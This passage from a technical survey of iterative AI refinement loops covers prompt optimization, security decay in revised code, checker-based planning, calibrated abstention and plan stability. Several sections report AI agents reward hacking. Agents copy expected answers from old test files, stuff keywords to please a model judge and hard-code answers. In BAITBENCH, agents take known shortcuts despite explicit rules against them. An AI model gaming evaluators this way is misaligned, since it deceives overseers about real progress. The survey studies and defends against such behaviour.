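| Neglecting an unmeasured property | The plan gains two on-time stops by leaving the driver no break | Measure the breaks separately |
| Overfitting the test examples | A prompt for planning any day's route gains rules that suit only the 20 test days | Score the prompt on new days |

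Exploiting flaws in the evaluator is often called *reward hacking*, although many researchers also use the term for other kinds of false progress. The proposer doesn't need to understand a flaw to exploit it, because a loop that keeps whatever scores higher will tend to find it.

### Examples from prompt optimization

One of Wahi's loops tuned the instructions of a model that rated software from 1 to 5, aiming to match reference ratings. The proposer replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then wrote prose without ratings, and the test software silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the model's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop accepted the placeholder.

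In another case, agents reviewing contracts could open a folder of old test results that included the expected answers. They copied the answers and passed all 47 cases, but without file access the pass rate was 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the copying because one expected answer mistakenly required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest review would do. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each test suite, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

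A third loop found that a model judge favoured certain keywords, and it told the agent to put them into every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before.

Wahi also reports a case of overfitting. A rating prompt tuned on 15 software directories agreed exactly with the reference ratings on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The full set includes those 15, so agreement on the other 39 must have been about 41%. Some of this gap may come from the reference ratings, because engineers rated the first 15 directories and a model rated the rest.

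### One model as writer and judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether a loop could drift away from human judgment without any change to the model's weights. One model acted as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments, the author revised it, and this repeated five times. The loop ran on 23 human-written essays, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old. Three human annotators rated each version using the judge's written criteria, without seeing the other versions.

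With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which was given one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ratings. The inflation therefore came from judging inside the loop, not from a weak judge alone.

The team also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. Scores diverged from human ratings when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, whether one or three, and the gap was larger with three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the criteria in the same way. With only 23 essays per setting, the study could have missed a smaller gap, but scoring each version in a fresh prompt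 is an easy precaution. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, though less so, and the human ratings of its later essays rose.

Pan and colleagues contrast their result with that of another 2024 paper, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement. Simulated readers judged the revised tweets more engaging, but the tweets also became more toxic. The engagement score did not measure toxicity, so even a perfectly accurate score would not have stopped the tweets from getting worse.

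*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that scores can also become inflated when a model's weights change. It trained a small Gemma model on the model's own verdicts about its answers to maths problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers the model approved rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy.

### Shortcuts that current agents take

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three prediction tasks with shortcuts that raise a public test score but fail on hidden data. In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and the value to predict is

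$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}.$$

The features $x$ predict the first term. The offset $b_e$ is random for each entity, so a program can learn it only from earlier rows about the same entity. The public test has the same entities as the training data, so a program can score well there by looking up each entity's average. The hidden test has new entities, which have no averages to look up.

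Seven agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, repeatedly edited a program and scored it on the public test. Model judges classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, but Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In tasks with a numerical target, every program classified as a hack did worse on the hidden data.

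In half of the runs, the prompt asked only for a better public score, so looking up the entity was arguably what the agents had been told to do. The other runs included an explicit rule against such shortcuts, so they are better evidence. The rule lowered the average hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. Requiring agents to justify each experiment's validity did not help. Six of the seven agents had named the shortcut or questioned the method in at least 88% of their hacked runs, so ignorance explains little of this behaviour.

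The same thing happens in ordinary software tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) found that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. Models sometimes solve and sometimes fail the problems it used, so the finding may not apply to routine work. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) confirms on a separate task that agents hard-code answers for a visible metric, and that hidden tests expose this.

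### Security after repeated revision

Two studies tested what happens to a program's security when a model keeps revising it. Neither loop had an acceptance rule.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of instruction, producing 400 revised programs, which the team checked with scanners and by hand. The average number of vulnerabilities per program was 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

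The headline result is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The original programs had no known vulnerabilities, so the percentage must compare the fifth round with an earlier revision.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 24 Python and Java programs. Each program went through ten rounds of revision under each of four kinds of instruction, which gave 96 chains. GPT-4o again made the revisions, and the scanner Semgrep counted vulnerabilities. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than at the start.

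| Instruction | Vulnerabilities found by Shukla and colleagues | Chains that got worse in Chen and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| Improve the code, with no details | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

Chen and colleagues' rates are approximate. The four average 41.0%, which does not match the overall 43.7% if each instruction had 24 chains.

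Asking for better security reduced the damage in both studies but did not prevent it. Shukla and colleagues found a net security improvement in 27% of the security-focused rounds, mostly among the first three. Some of the other rounds may have left security unchanged rather than made it worse. The improvements typically came from added input checks and better error handling. In later rounds, new and subtler flaws outweighed these gains. For example, the model replaced calls to standard encryption libraries with its own code, or added layers of protection that did not work together.

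### Turning requests into checked constraints

An instruction such as "keep this code secure" competes with every other request in the prompt, and nothing enforces it. Chen and colleagues' remedy is to convert it into constraints that a program can check. They adapt *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), in which a verifier rejects a faulty program and returns a case that shows the fault, so that the next attempt can avoid it. One round works as follows:

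1. An agent searches the current program for protective code. It looks for function names that begin with words such as "validate", and traces the path from user input to risky operations to find the checks in between. It also adds general rules, for example that database queries must keep user input separate from commands.
2. The agent records each protective element as an *anchor*, a pattern that software can search for. The loss of a hard anchor blocks a revision, while the loss of a soft one only produces a warning.
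3. A second agent gets the request, the anchors and lessons from earlier failures, and writes a new version.
4. A gate runs the program's tests, scans for new vulnerabilities, checks the number of added and deleted lines against a limit, and looks for every hard anchor. The new version must pass all four checks.
5. If it fails, the next attempt gets a report that names the broken constraint. The loop turns repeated failures into general lessons, such as not to delete validation functions. If all attempts fail, the program stays as it was.

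In one case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that checked user input. The scanner found nothing wrong because the database queries were still safe, but the gate rejected the change because an anchor was missing.

A legitimate reorganization may need to move protected code, so the loop can transfer an anchor to the new code if it gives the same protection. But anchors are only proxies for that protection. One that checks only a function's name and parameters would still pass if the function stopped rejecting anything, unless a test covered that case.

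In the delivery loop, the equivalent would be to replace "give the driver a reasonable break" with a check for 30 free minutes between 11:00 and 14:00.

### What the constraints achieved and what they cost

Chen and colleagues compared their method with simpler defences, using GPT-5-Nano as the proposer. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not part of the gate, reviewed the first and last versions for latent flaws that a scanner can miss, such as deleted checks.

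| Defence | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities (scanner) | Chains with more latent flaws (reviewer) | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Scanner gate | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Test and scanner gate | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full method | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The zeros in the scanner column follow from the design, since these gates reject any version with a worse scan. The reviewer's findings are more informative. The paper's headline result is a fall from 20.8% to 2.1%, but 20.8% is the rate for the loop with a scanner gate. The unprotected loop was at 12.5%, so the full method improves on it by about 10 percentage points.

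Chen and colleagues also conclude that a scanner gate makes latent flaws more common, perhaps because the model makes larger changes after a clean scan. Out of 96 chains, the rates correspond to 20 with the gate and 12 without it. Chance could produce a gap that large, so the conclusion needs a larger test.

The full method changed about a fifth fewer lines than the unprotected loop, which could explain part of its benefit. That can't be the main reason, because the combined test and scanner gate changed even fewer lines and did much worse.

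The protection lowered task completion. The full method completed 77.1% of the requested tasks and its gate rejected 38.9% of attempts, while the unprotected loop completed every task. Using lessons from failures raised the success rate of retries from 23.2% to 52.7% and task completion from 66.2% to 77.1%. The ablations report scanner results but not latent flaws, so they do not show how much of the drop to 2.1% came from the anchors.

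### Does iteration itself cause the decay?

Both security studies show that code can get worse over repeated revisions. They do not establish that repetition is the cause, because each round also changed what the program did or how it worked.

Growth in the code may also explain the rise in vulnerabilities. In Shukla and colleagues' data, each 10% increase in complexity was associated with a 14.3% increase in vulnerabilities. In a regression that also accounted for the type of instruction, complexity was a stronger predictor than the round number (standardized coefficients of 0.64 and 0.28), though the round number still contributed. The 400 programs descend from only ten originals, so this evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests.

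*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) provides evidence that the type of change matters more than size or repetition. Six models wrote solutions to 542 small tasks, then extended them in seven further steps. The original tests ran after every step. Depending on the model, the solutions to between 40% and 73% of tasks passed fewer tests at the end than at the start.

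With GPT-4o, the average pass rate fell from 90.2% to 75.9% over the first two extensions, which added input checks and support for more input types and increased the code from 9 to 28 lines. Over the next four extensions, the code grew to 79 lines, but the pass rate fell by only another 1.1 points. The extensions always came in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of their type from the effect of their position. Still, a steady loss per round or per added line would not produce this pattern.

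Human reviewers classified 384 of the failures. They attributed 56% to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, such as a new check that rejected valid input, and 21% to lost context. A gate that reran the earlier tests and allowed one retry from the last passing version raised DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate from 75.8% to 87.9%. The gate used the same tests as the final measurement, so the gain shows only that rerunning tests helps preserve the behaviour they cover.

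In both security studies, specific requests for new features did more damage than a general request to improve the code, so vague instructions do not explain much of the decay. A feature request gives the model a clear goal, but that goal does not include security.

Imperfect scanners are a more serious problem because they can overstate decay as well as miss it. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) examined 5,968 runs in which models repaired cloud configuration code using a scanner's error reports. In 13.8% of runs, at least one security check appeared to pass and then fail. Under a stricter definition, the share was 3.3%.

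The two counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a configuration. If a check passes for one storage area and fails for another in both rounds, the broad count records a loss although nothing has changed. The strict count requires a check to pass everywhere and then fail everywhere, so it misses cases where only one of two storage areas loses its encryption. The true rate probably lies between the two. Many runs had no two successive scans to compare, so the rate per repair is more useful. Even by the strict count, a loss occurred in 5.2% of repairs, which would give a 23% chance of at least one loss over five independent repairs.

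These losses occurred while security improved overall. The average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.4% after four repairs, then dipped to 82.6% after the fifth, though the averages cover different sets of programs. This loop received security feedback in every round, unlike GPT-4o in the two earlier studies.

Measures that count only the chains that got worse can also exaggerate decay. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, between 4.2% and 10.5% of chains ended with more serious vulnerabilities than they started with. But the average number per program changed by +0.13, −0.01 and −0.13, because increases in some chains were nearly offset by decreases in others.

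### Newer agents on longer projects

Most of these results come from older models, but newer ones still let code deteriorate in ways that nobody scores. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 36 projects to build in stages. At each stage the agent received a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the tests or the previous conversation. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no agent completed a whole project without a failure.

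The team also measured *structural erosion*, the share of a program's complexity in functions with more than ten independent paths through the code. Each function's weight is its number of paths times the square root of its length in lines. For example, a function with 16 paths and 25 lines weighs 80, as much as four functions with 5 paths and 16 lines each combined. A program made of these five functions has an erosion of 50%.

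Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' projects and in 53% of 473 human-written code repositories, so growth of the code alone may account for part of the rise. Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion rises five times as fast per step in agents' code, but this comparison is less fair because an agent's step adds a whole set of features, while a human step is a single saved change that may be tiny.

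Asking three GPT models for cleaner code lowered their average erosion by a third to more than half. Erosion still rose from stage to stage in two of them, but with GPT-5.4, quality improved over the project. GPT-5.5 passed all tests less often with this prompt, at 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%.

Unscored properties can also improve. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a loop repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness and selected versions by their grades on research tasks. On a separate set of graphics-chip tasks, reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% and then 32% for later versions, compared with 39% for a human-designed agent. The loop selected harnesses using a different score from the one that guided the agent's work, which may have made shortcuts less rewarding. However, the experiment did not identify which rewrites caused the change.

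## Iterative planning with an outside checker

A program can often check a plan step by step to confirm that every action is possible, which is a stricter test than a sample of tasks or a model's opinion. In *generate-check-revise planning*, a language model proposes a complete plan, a checker looks for errors, and the model revises the plan until the checker accepts it or the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

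Much of the research on such loops describes problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description gives the starting state, the goal and the available actions. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it is taken, and *effects*, which are true afterwards. For the delivery van, the action "hand over parcel 7" could require that the van is at stop 7 with parcel 7 on board. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions are true when it is taken and the final state meets the goal. VAL, a widely used checker, tests this by applying the actions in order.

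### Sound and complete checkers

A *sound* checker never accepts an invalid plan, however unreliable the proposer is. A *complete* checker never rejects a valid plan, so the loop stops as soon as the proposer finds one, instead of discarding it and perhaps ending with a worse plan.

Neither property ensures that the proposer will ever find a valid plan. A sound checker also tests plans only against its description of the world, so if that description leaves out the driver's break, VAL will accept a plan without one.

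Outside formal planning, checkers usually cover only part of what makes a plan work. *Prefix Executability* (2026) uses a checklist for agents that call software tools. The checklist rejects a plan if, for example, a step calls a tool that does not exist or needs a value that no earlier step supplies. This catches plans that would fail partway, but a plan could pass every item and still not do what the user wanted.

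### The debate over self-criticism

In 2023 and 2024, researchers disagreed about whether a language model could check its own solutions. Those who thought it could argued that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had GPT-4 both write and check plans, and found that it accepted many invalid ones.

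*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) later reported a larger test of GPT-4, with 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it had to colour points so that no two linked points had the same colour. In Blocksworld, it had to restack blocks into a given arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions. Loops with feedback ran for up to 15 rounds.

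| | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Sound checker, first error reported | Sound checker, up to 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% |

GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of valid Mystery plans, so the loop discarded correct answers and moved on to worse ones. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 18.6% of invalid plans. If these errors were independent, the loop would accept an invalid plan within 15 rounds on 95% of the problems GPT-4 could not solve.

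In the last column, GPT-4 received no feedback, only the same prompt each time until the checker accepted an answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the criticism matters little. Blocksworld is an exception, with 87% success when the feedback named the first error and 60% when it only reported that the plan was wrong, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

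In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati proposed the "LLM-Modulo" design, in which the language model supplies ideas and an outside verifier sends back errors and certifies the final plan. He also warned of a Clever Hans effect, in which a person who knows the right answer can steer a model towards it without noticing. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was reading people's reactions.

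*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argued the opposite, that better prompting alone could surpass results obtained with external verifiers. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues then showed in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) that self-criticism can work on the same kind of puzzle. They prompted the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. After up to ten rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. With a majority vote over five critiques per round, it reached 89.3%, close to the 91.5% achieved with a perfect checker.

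The details of the prompt strongly affected success. On problems with up to seven blocks, the full prompt raised the success rate from about 56% to 79.5%. The rate was 74.4% without the description of the actions, 64.0% when the three-step procedure was also removed, and 57.5% with a general request to verify the plan. The critique seems to have worked because the model carried out VAL's procedure itself, which may partly explain the disagreement with the earlier studies. The most common remaining error was accepting invalid plans, and with a perfect checker, success on these harder problems reached 92.7%.

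### Where reasoning models stand

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have changed both halves of the debate. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new problems in eight domains. These were far harder than the usual problems, with hundreds of blocks in some Blocksworld problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and GPT-5 solved 205, while the best of three classical planners (programs that search systematically for a plan) solved 234 with 30 minutes per problem. GPT-3.5 solved none. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell to 152.

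The models had no tools or feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro still produced valid plans for 245 of the 360 problems and failed on the other 115, so "LLMs can't plan" is no longer a fair summary. The team used VAL to identify the valid plans, and a user would need a similar check.

Models have also become much better at checking plans. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked models whether plans were valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%. The plans came from PlanBench, whose plans are mostly short, so the result may not carry over to long ones. If a model judged ten-step plans with 99.6% accuracy and its errors were independent from step to step, it would judge a 500-step plan without error about 82% of the time. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) trained small models on plans of up to 100 actions and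 tested them on plans of up to 200. Accuracy held up in some domains and declined in others.

Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan into a formal description for a model checker, a program that proves whether a system has a given property. This made GPT-5 less accurate. The checker could not process 6.9% of GPT-5's translations and gave the right verdict on 95.9% of the rest, so it was right for about 89% of all plans. Some translations passed the check but did not fully reflect the original plan. A sound checker therefore does not protect against a faulty translation, and someone has to verify the description as well as the plan.

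### Feedback from a symbolic checker

*SAGE* (2026) uses about 250 lines of handwritten rules, and no language model, to check plans for a simulated household robot. It reports that feedback listing the specific rules a plan broke led to more reliable repairs than free-form self-criticism.

In *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the model three kinds of feedback. The first covers syntax errors, such as misspelled actions. The second comes from VAL and covers actions that can't be carried out. For the third, a *plan recognizer* infers which of several possible goals the plan appears aimed at, and the feedback reports any mismatch with the real goal. The model gets the feedback as written corrections, along with its earlier attempts, for at most five rounds.

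| | Blocksworld, no feedback | Blocksworld, with feedback | Mystery, no feedback | Mystery, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

The size of the gain is uncertain. In a separate ablation on Blocksworld, GPT-4o solved 53.3% without feedback instead of 35.5%, and adding feedback to a plain-language prompt contributed 14.5 points. The experiments also lack a comparison with fresh attempts. In the 2024 tests, 15 fresh attempts with a sound checker raised GPT-4's Blocksworld score from 40% to 68%, a similar rise. No ablation removes only the plan recognizer, so its contribution is unknown.

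### Rule lists with probabilistic guarantees

VAL assumes that actions always work. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) deals with actions that can fail. In its main test, a robot on a grid has to visit three goals in order and avoid a moving obstacle. Each move succeeds 70% of the time and slips to either side 15% of the time.

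The language model writes an ordered list of rules because a fixed sequence of moves would soon go wrong. One rule might allow any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal with no chance of it slipping into the obstacle's path. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes how likely the robot is to meet each requirement, assuming the least favourable choice wherever the rules allow several moves. For example, the robot must have at least an 80% chance of reaching each goal and at least a 70% chance of avoiding the obstacle on each leg.

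The feedback covers up to three failed requirements. For each, it lists the two situations from which runs most often fail, the rule that applied there, the moves that rule allowed, and the immediate risk of each move. In one case, the chance of avoiding the obstacle was 18.7%. According to the feedback, the cause was a rule that allowed a move with a 15% risk of collision. The model's next version excluded risky moves from that rule. The feedback never includes the best move, because the model could use it to write a rule that works on only one map.

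The system runs six or eight chains of revisions, each up to seven rounds long, and a program then improves the best lists with small edits. Before using a list on a new map, the system checks it on that map with PRISM. Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91.3% of new random grids and 89.4% of new grids with regular layouts, many of them larger than the training grids. The best results from other methods were 77.0% and 60.2%, respectively. If no stored list passes and the system can't generate one that does, it postpones the run or, where possible, computes a strategy for that one map. No list passed on long games of Pac-Man, though the limit for passing was very close to the best achievable result.

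Feedback clearly helped on the random grids. Independent restarts under the same limits raised the share of grids that passed only slightly, from 76.2% on the model's first attempt to 77.0%. Arya and colleagues contrast this result with the earlier finding that fresh attempts do as well as feedback. The results may differ because PRISM's feedback identifies the faulty rule and measures the risk, which is more useful than just reporting that the answer is wrong.

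The guarantee holds only if the model of the environment is exact. If wheel wear raised the chance of slipping from 15% to 20% on each side, the computed probabilities would no longer apply.

### Acting only when predictions agree

Often nobody has a model that a checker could use. After a cyberattack, a security team has logs and alerts but no complete description of what each countermeasure will do. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, therefore use disagreement among a language model's own predictions as a warning sign. Their system chooses one action at a time:

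1. The model proposes $N$ candidate actions, such as isolating a server or blocking an address.
2. For each candidate $i$, it predicts the remaining recovery time $T_i$ after that action, counted in further actions.
3. The system computes a consistency score from these predictions.
4. If the score is above a threshold $\gamma$, the system takes the action with the shortest predicted recovery.
5. Otherwise it *abstains*. It tests that action in a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the network, or asks an expert. It then adds the result to the prompt and returns to the first step.

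The consistency score is

$$\lambda = \exp\left(-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(T_i-\bar T)^2\right),$$

where $\bar T$ is the average prediction and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly disagreement counts. The score is 1 if all the predictions are equal and approaches 0 as they spread out. With $\beta = 0.1$, predictions of 10, 12 and 14 have an average squared deviation of 2.67 and a score of about 0.77. Predictions of 5, 12 and 19 have the same average, but their score is about 0.04. A threshold of 0.5 would let the system act in the first case and make it abstain in the second.

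The experiments used much stricter settings, with three candidates, $\beta = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.9. If the predictions are whole numbers, the system acts only when all three are identical, because 10, 10 and 11 score just 0.82.

The score compares different actions, so its spread may be wide because one candidate is much better than the others, not because the model is uncertain. In that case, the system runs an unnecessary test.

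### The calibration guarantee and the regret bound

Hammar and colleagues call an action a hallucination if it does not reduce the expected time to recovery. To set the threshold, they collect $n$ sets of candidates for which the system's choice would be a hallucination. For a tolerated risk $\kappa$, the threshold is the consistency score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\kappa)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. With 100 sets and a risk of 5%, this is the 96th score, so the system would act on at most four of the 100 bad choices. If a new set with a bad choice is drawn independently from the same distribution, the probability that the system acts on that choice is at most $\kappa$.

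The second result concerns the rounds of feedback. For a finite set $A$ of possible actions, the expected regret after $K$ rounds is at most

$$C\sqrt{|A|\,K\ln K}$$

for some constant $C$. With ten actions, 20 rounds and $C = 1$, this comes to 24.5 recovery steps in total, or 1.2 per round, and the average shrinks as the rounds continue.

The bound depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the model chooses each action with exactly the probability that the action is best, given all the feedback so far. The second is that the feedback is a number that, on average, equals the action's true effect on recovery time. In the experiments, the feedback was a written explanation of why an action would or wouldn't work, so the bound does not apply to the system Hammar and colleagues ran.

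They tested it on 25 incidents from four public data sets, using a fine-tuned DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. Recovery took 12.0 actions on average, compared with 16.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models. The larger models apparently had neither the fine-tuning nor the feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. The ablations are more informative. Without the predictions and the feedback, recovery took 21 actions. Without abstention, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2% to 6%. The system asked for feedback 2.2 times on average, and about half of these requests were unnecessary.

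### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee limits how often the system acts when its choice is bad. People are more likely to want to know what share of the system's actions are bad, which also depends on the model. Suppose 30% of choices are bad, and the system acts on 5% of those and half of the good ones. Then about 4% of its actions are bad. With a weaker model, 90% of choices might be bad, and the system might still act on 5% of those but only a tenth of the good ones. The guarantee would still hold, but about 82% of its actions would be bad.

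The 5% also applies to only a single set of candidates. Each new set gives a bad choice another chance to pass, as with the retries in Wahi's PROCTOR. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one bad choice passes over ten bad sets in a row is about 40%.

Feedback should make later sets better, but it also changes their distribution. The calibration sets came from prompts about example incidents. After an abstention, the prompt also contains a test result, and the model may respond with three variations on whatever the result seemed to favour. Their predictions would then agree more often than those in the calibration data, even if the actions are poor. Adding calibration sets from later rounds would help, as would limiting retries.

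A model can also be consistently wrong. If it misidentifies the infected server, it may predict a recovery time of 10 for three equally useless actions, which gives a perfect score of 1. Calibration accounts for such errors only as often as they occur in the calibration data, so it gives little protection against a new kind of attack.

The measured results suggest such a gap. If the threshold had stopped 95% of bad actions and let most good ones through, the share of hallucinations should have fallen from 6% to roughly 0.3%, but it fell only to 2%. The ablation was not designed to test this, and the figures are small and rounded, but they are a reason to measure the whole loop's error rate instead of relying on the bound.

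### Anchoring on the first plan

Even accurate feedback may fail to correct a bad start. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a wrong assumption can survive several rounds of revision while the wording around it improves. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often feedback corrected plans that misleading material had pushed in a wrong direction. The first round corrected 46% of the plans, the second corrected 13% of the remainder, and the third corrected 7% of those still wrong, so about 44% were never corrected in the three rounds.

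Later rounds face harder cases, but further experiments suggested that this was only part of the explanation. Wrong directions survived less often when the prompt contained only the latest round instead of the full history. The earlier plan therefore seems to limit how much later revisions change.

This is a reason to start over occasionally, at least while nobody depends on the current plan. Arya and colleagues run several chains, partly because a single one can stall on a poor first answer, then use the checker's results to choose among them. If the checker is sound, a loop anchored to its first answer wastes rounds but can't get an invalid plan accepted. When a model judges its own plan, the same mistaken assumption may cause errors in both the plan and the check.

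## Plan stability: repairing a plan or making a new one

While nobody depends on a plan, the loop can start over with little disruption. Once a driver has loaded the van and 20 customers have arrival times, the disruption from a new plan may outweigh the improvement.

*Plan stability* is the similarity between a new plan and the one it replaces. When a plan no longer fits the world, *replanning* makes a new one from scratch, while *plan repair* adapts the old one. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) argued that stability is valuable and compared the two methods. Its repair method kept more of the old plan than replanning did and was more efficient.

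According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), Fox and colleagues borrowed the word "stability" from control theory by analogy. Here it refers only to how similar the new plan is to the original, so a stable plan can still be a bad one.

Changing a plan creates work for other people who act on it. A manager who approved the plan has to check the changes, and a customer who arranged to be home at ten has to reschedule. Software agents that coordinate with the plan may also have to revise their own plans.

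### Plan distance and preservation

*Plan distance* measures how much a revision changes. Fox and colleagues count the actions that appear in only one of the two plans:

$$D(P,P') = |P \setminus P'| + |P' \setminus P|.$$

The first term is the number of actions the revision removed, and the second is the number it added. *Preservation* is the share of the old plan's commitments that remain unchanged.

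Suppose each action in the delivery plan specifies a stop and its promised time. If a revision changes the times of three stops, it removes three actions and adds three, so $D$ is 6 and preservation is 17/20, or 85%. If the actions specified only the stops, $D$ would be 0 for any reordering, even one that changed every customer's time. As with edit budgets, $D$ is useful only if the actions include the commitments people rely on.

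*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) reports results from Fox and colleagues. In one set of planning problems, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%. Repair's advantage grew with problem size.

### Three ways to revise a trip

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies for revising travel itineraries that a traveller had already accepted. In 500 cases, one flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. A valid revision existed for 375 of these, and for the other 125 the right response was to report that none existed. Another 200 cases, all solvable, had two or three disruptions at once.

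- **Full replanning:** A language model extracts the traveller's requirements, and Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, builds a new itinerary. It does not try to stay close to the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair:** A program called IPyHOPPER arranges the old plan as a tree of tasks and subtasks. It replaces the part that contains the failed action, and moves up to a larger part if that does not work. It uses no language model.
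- **Local editing:** A language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items. It gets two planning rounds for one disruption and one more for each additional disruption.

A revision had to meet all the original requirements, including budget and timing. The table gives average edits and preservation for successful revisions only.

| Strategy and model | Success, single | Edits | Preserved | Success, compound | Edits | Preserved |
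|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Full replanning, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 6.6 | 65% | 85.5% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Full replanning, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 84.0% | 9.0 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |
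| Local editing, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 1.0 | 92% | 75.5% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing, Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 1.0 | 92% | 67.0% | 2.2 | 86% |

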